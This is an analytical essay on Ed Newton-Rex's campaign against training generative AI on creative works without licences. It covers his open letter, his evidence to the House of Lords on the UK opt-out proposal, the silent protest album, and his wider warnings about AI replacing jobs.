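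One of Newton-Rex's arguments should appeal to developers themselves. He cited a study of 14,000 websites that AI companies commonly use for training. Among the most valuable sites, the share that restricted access rose from 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. If publishers keep shutting out scrapers, the supply of free training data will shrink for everyone, including researchers and new companies.

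### The Statement on AI Training

On the day of the TED talk, Newton-Rex published the Statement on AI Training, a one-sentence open letter. It describes training generative AI on creative works without a licence as a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of those who made them, and calls for it to be forbidden.

The sentence leaves out fair use, payment and the law of any particular country. An illustrator who hates generative AI could sign it, and so could a record company negotiating to license its catalogue to an AI developer. It is an objection only to unlicensed training, as was Newton-Rex's talk, in which he said he was not arguing "that AI should not exist". But the threat to livelihoods, as he described it to Aversano, comes from what the models can produce, so licensing the training data does not remove it.

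He told the Guardian that the people who had signed the letter were "very worried", then made his argument about engineers, computing power and data. The signatories included Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, the actor Kevin Bacon and Thom Yorke of Radiohead, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*. The letter had about 10,000 signatures when he posted it on X, and he told the TED audience it had 11,000. Two days later it had around 20,000, and by 25 October more than 30,000, according to The Authors Guild (2024), which was helping to collect them. King's College London now puts the total at more than 50,000.

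The numbers are good evidence that opposition extended well beyond musicians and a few celebrities, but they don't measure what proportion of artists agreed, because organisations recruited signatories from their members and anybody could sign. On wider opinion, Newton-Rex cited an April 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 60 per cent of respondents said companies should not be allowed to train on publicly available data and 19 per cent said they should. In the same poll, 74 per cent said AI companies should compensate the people who provide their data.

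## The UK copyright campaign and the wider warnings of 2025

In December 2024, the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. The government's preferred option would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Newton-Rex campaigned against the plan throughout 2025, first with an album of recordings of empty rooms and later in evidence to the House of Lords. He also began to warn that AI companies wanted to replace workers of every kind, not only musicians and writers.

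### The proposal and the government's defence

In the UK, anyone who copies a protected work needs permission unless an exception applies. The existing exception for text and data mining (using software to analyse large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research. The government wanted a broader exception that included commercial AI training and let copyright owners opt out. European Union law has contained a similar rule since 2019. The government tied the exception to transparency measures under which developers would disclose more about their training data.

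Ministers presented the change as a way to settle an unclear area of law. Newton-Rex later complained about this to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*AI and copyright*, 2025). By his count, the minister Chris Bryant had told the House of Commons nine times that copyright law was uncertain. Newton-Rex also said that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had argued on podcasts that Britain needed a change to compete with China.

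The plan was meant to let developers know what they could use and let owners who objected keep their work out. That is fair to owners only if opting out is practical.

### Why he says opt-outs fail

Newton-Rex told the committee on 2 December 2025 that opt-outs were "both unworkable and unfair", using his own choral music as an example. A choir buys his sheet music from a shop and performs it. Sometimes the choir records the performance, or a station broadcasts it. Nobody contacts him, because the choir has already paid for the music, so he cannot opt that recording out of training. He could block AI companies from his own website, but they could still use a copy on somebody else's.

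A defender of the plan could propose a central register that developers would have to check before training. This would help with exact copies of a recording, which software can match, but a composition would be much harder to recognise in a new performance by an amateur choir.

He thought it mattered even more that most people never respond to opt-out schemes. When he ran one at an AI company, fewer than 10 per cent of eligible people opted out. He said the rest had missed the email or were not sure what it meant, and that even people who sold opt-out services would admit in private that "no one really opts out".

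He did not name the company or say how many people it had contacted, and some of those who stayed in may have been happy to. But another witness, Reema Selhi, gave the committee a reason to doubt that everyone who fails to opt out has consented. She worked for DACS, which manages copyright for visual artists and had surveyed 1,000 of them. Many were worried about training without permission, while 84 per cent would license their work if paid. Artists with those views might stay in only because they missed an email. Selhi added that some creators make 1,000 or 2,000 images a day and would have to opt all of them out.

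Better software might one day solve the problem of stray copies, but many people would still not answer emails about opting out. A government that chooses an opt-out system is therefore deciding what happens to most people's work, regardless of what they would have chosen.

### Whether the law was uncertain

Newton-Rex told the committee that the uncertainty ministers described did not exist. He was less categorical when Baroness Fleet asked about academics who wanted to update copyright law. He said some copyright lawyers thought AI training was all fair use and others thought it was obviously illegal, and that lawyers disagreed in Britain as well as in the United States.

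The British courts had not settled the question either. Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI because, as Newton-Rex explained, it could not prove that the company had trained its model in the UK. He thought Stability would "almost certainly have lost" if the court had ruled on training. His argument is strong when a company copies songs in London to train a commercial product, since no existing exception obviously covers that. The law protects British musicians less when the copying happens abroad.

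He was more convincing about the effect of the ministers' remarks. He was "very confident" that some British AI companies had put off licensing because they hoped the government would make it unnecessary. Selhi had experienced this directly when DACS approached almost every company that made image generators and many said they would wait for the result of the consultation.

### Why AI companies do not license more

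Newton-Rex said the industry lacked the will to license training data, and that nothing technical prevented it. He traced this to OpenAI's early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 7,087 books from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and its paper described the books as unpublished. For GPT-2, the company collected eight million documents by following links from popular Reddit posts. He said it then used a dataset of pirated books for GPT-3 and became more secretive about its sources.

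Other developers followed. EleutherAI, a research group that wanted to open the field to outsiders, released a dataset called The Pile. It included Books3, a set of almost 200,000 pirated books that Newton-Rex said Meta, Apple and Nvidia had used. He told the committee that when someone working on The Pile asked whether this was legal, a colleague replied that if they were caught, "it won't only be us".

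This account of the industry is less charitable than the one he gave in 2023, when he told Sifted that he did not think companies were being evil. But it does not assume that the people in the industry are unusually bad. The first models were research projects that made no money, and each later developer could point to what others had already done. He also knew of investors who had turned down companies because licensing their data would give them higher costs than competitors that did not license theirs.

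Newton-Rex said AI companies and rights holders had made at least 30 very large deals before 2025 began, which he offered as evidence that licensing was possible. HarperCollins was licensing books for $5,000 each, and his own team at Stability AI had agreed to share revenue. Selhi warned the committee against counting every such agreement as a copyright licence. She said the AI search company Perplexity had made its deal with Getty to get access to high-quality images and the information attached to them. No AI company had wanted to pay for DACS's own collection of about 200,000 images. If she is right, developers paid for convenience in some of these deals, which is not evidence that they accept a duty to pay for permission.

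Newton-Rex had seen the most demand for licences in music. He put this down partly to employees who cared about music, and partly to record companies' reputation for suing and winning. That explanation fits his complaint about ministers, because developers have less reason to pay if they expect the legal risk to disappear. When Viscount Colville asked why a working market would need any regulatory push, Newton-Rex conceded that it did, but expected the push to come mainly from lawsuits.

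### Transparency and the risk of driving developers away

He wanted the government to rule out the new exception and make developers disclose their training data in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. A developer would disclose which large collections it had started from, how it had filtered them, and which web addresses it had visited and when. A composer could then check whether her work was included.

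Colville said developers had repeatedly told the committee that gathering such detail would be too expensive. Newton-Rex answered that they already had it. He said a company that plans to train another model next year keeps a record of where it found its data, and that OpenAI had published the 1,000 web domains that contributed most to GPT-2. He accepted that nobody fully understands how a trained model works, but said this was a separate matter from knowing what data it was trained on.

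He and Selhi disagreed about who should see the records. She thought developers could disclose them confidentially while negotiating a licence, but he insisted that they be published, because individual creators would otherwise never get access. His demand is stricter than the requirement for his own certificate, which lets companies describe their data to Fairly Trained in confidence.

Colville also said that EU rules, which ask for much less, were already putting developers off. Newton-Rex replied that if a company "has stolen half the world's work", he was "perfectly fine with putting them off coming here". His position is morally consistent but does not address the practical worry, because a developer that leaves Britain can still train on British music under another country's law, and the musicians may get nothing.

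His better answer was that Britain should press for international agreement. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that the US and China have also signed, bars exceptions that "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author". He thought an exception for models that compete with authors would do that, and cited the barrister Nicholas Caddick's opinion that the government's plan might breach the treaty. However, the EU's members have signed the convention too, and countries can disagree about what is unreasonable.

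### The government's retreat

By the time of the hearing, the government had stopped recommending an opt-out. Baroness Keeley, who chaired the committee, said that Kyle's successor Liz Kendall and the culture secretary Lisa Nandy had spoken of a "reset" and now had no preferred option.

Newton-Rex welcomed this, but pointed out that the government had at first regretted announcing a preference without admitting that the preference was wrong. He and the other witnesses wanted ministers to reject the exception outright, as Australia had recently done. He also distrusted the proposed creative content exchange, a government-backed marketplace. Private marketplaces already existed, and he feared that ministers would use a new one to make an exception more acceptable. He had no evidence that they intended to, but the plan they had withdrawn gave him some reason for suspicion.

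### *Is This What We Want?*

Newton-Rex had made a much simpler version of his case in February 2025, as the consultation was closing, with *Is This What We Want?*, an album of 12 recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. It credits more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Damon Albarn. The one-word track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies".

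Broadcasters could play the album in their reports. *Kate Bush and Imogen Heap's new album against AI* (Veltman, 2025), a report for the US network NPR, explained the opt-out plan in one sentence and then played a few moments of a silent room. Newton-Rex told Veltman that the empty spaces and the "negative effect on people's livelihoods" were "what we think the result of the government's proposals would be". He left out fair use, datasets and the details of licensing.

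Veltman placed the album in a long tradition of silent protest. In Haydn's "Farewell" Symphony, the players leave the stage one by one, which persuaded the composer's patron to let his overworked musicians go home. In 1937, the chorus girls at a Los Angeles jazz club sat down on stage and refused to perform until the owner raised their pay. Both protests worked, but in each the performers withheld their work from the person who could meet their demands. The album was more like a petition than a strike, because the musicians withheld nothing from the government or the AI companies, and the companies could keep using all the music the musicians had already released.

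The New Statesman published a sharper assessment on 6 March, *Silent protest is falling on deaf ears*, in which MacNeill (2025) agreed with the cause but thought the method was weak. He argued that the album did nothing to show what human musicians can do, since John Cage had presented a silent piece in 1952 and a machine can easily copy a recording of an empty room. He wanted an angry anthem instead. He also noted that several Sony executives were reportedly among the 1,000 artists, although the label had been involved in releasing an AI dance track.

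The most popular track had 15,028 plays on Spotify when MacNeill wrote, worth about £25 to Help Musicians, the charity that was to receive the profits. The album was a poor fundraiser, but plays are a poor measure of whether it worked as a protest, since few people needed to listen to it to understand the message. MacNeill accepted that it had got people talking, though he credited the famous names. A label can also sell AI music and still object to training without a licence, so the Sony connection is less hypocritical than it looks.

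### "Theft" and "stealing"

Newton-Rex had moved from "exploitative" to "stealing" by his TED talk in October 2024, four months before "theft" appeared in the album's track titles. He also kept using the older word, writing in an April 2025 Hollywood Reporter column, *Creators Are Losing the AI Copyright Battle. We Have to Keep Fighting* (2025), that AI companies wanted to "exploit creators' work without paying them". He used both words in his evidence to the Lords.

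Other people have used the word "theft" to describe his views. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Music is Everywhere. Is it Legal?* (2025) introduces his October interview on the podcast Machines Like Us. In it, the host paraphrases Newton-Rex, writing that he "says it's theft". The introduction also says he spent most of a decade building a music generator for Stability AI, but he worked there for about a year. The second part of the Financial Times' September podcast series, *AI Music*, is titled "Theft machines?", but its programme notes do not attribute the phrase to him.

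Newton-Rex uses the word "theft" in the subtitle of his book, *The Intelligence Heist: The Inside Story of the Theft That Built AI*, which PublicAffairs plans to publish on 11 May 2027. The publisher's description repeats his argument about engineers, chips and data.

Critics could object that copyright infringement is not theft. Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief in England must intend to deprive the owner of the property permanently, and a songwriter still has her song after a developer copies it. Newton-Rex did not address this in his evidence to the Lords, his TED talk or his remarks to NPR. He could reply that he means "theft" in a moral sense, as people do when they accuse a comedian of stealing jokes. The album's slogan only makes sense if the word is used morally, because copying that the government had legalised would be lawful but, in his view, still wrong.

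The word "stealing" suits some of his examples better than others. Many people would use it for downloading 200,000 books from a pirate library. Fewer would use it for copying a web page that anybody can read for free, yet the phrase "half the world's work" covers both. By calling all of it stealing, he also assumes that the copying is illegal, which the courts are still deciding.

### From creators' pay to everyone's jobs

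In the Hollywood Reporter column, Newton-Rex called the dispute over training data perhaps "the defining struggle of this generation for the media industries". He made a much broader claim in the Guardian article *For Silicon Valley, AI isn’t just about replacing some jobs*, which described a venture capital firm's dinner in San Francisco. The speaker, who had sold an AI company for hundreds of millions of dollars, told the founders there that they were no longer limited to the "paltry market sizes" of earlier technologies and could replace the world's workers and collect their salaries, "all of them".

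In 2017, Newton-Rex expected AI to take some jobs in every industry. By 2025, he was writing about people who treated replacing all workers as a business plan. One after-dinner speech is good evidence of how investors pitch AI to founders, but not of whether the technology can do what they promise.

His usual remedy, requiring consent for the use of training data, does not help much here. A translator can ask for a share of the revenue from a model trained on her translations, but a warehouse worker who loses his job to a robot may have no copyright to license. Even with a perfect consent system, most of the workforce would be in the same position as the warehouse worker.

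In June, he discussed the wider future of AI on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. According to its chapter list, *Will AI Companies Respect Creators’ Rights?* (2025) has seven minutes on whether AI will improve living standards, five on authenticity in art and four on his resignation. The chapter titles show that his interests had widened, but they do not include his answers.

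The introduction to Machines Like Us also raised the question of what happens to human experience when machines make most art. It reported that 18 per cent of the songs uploaded to the streaming service Deezer were AI-generated. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer put the figure at more than half on peak days, but these tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. That low share so far fits Newton-Rex's 2023 prediction that AI would not affect human-made hits, though it is less reassuring for composers of background music.

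Some economists and free-market campaigners think the fear of mass replacement is misplaced. The Adam Smith Institute's *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?* responds to a Guardian article that accused Silicon Valley of wanting to own "the entire means of production". It argues that if machines did all the work, everybody would be "as rich as Croesus", because there would be far more of everything to go round.

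That depends on who receives the gains. If AI companies compete hard, prices should fall and the public will benefit, but then the companies cannot keep the salaries that the speaker in San Francisco promised. If a few of them avoid competition, they may keep the money, and people who have lost their wages will need another claim on it, such as shares or payments from the state.
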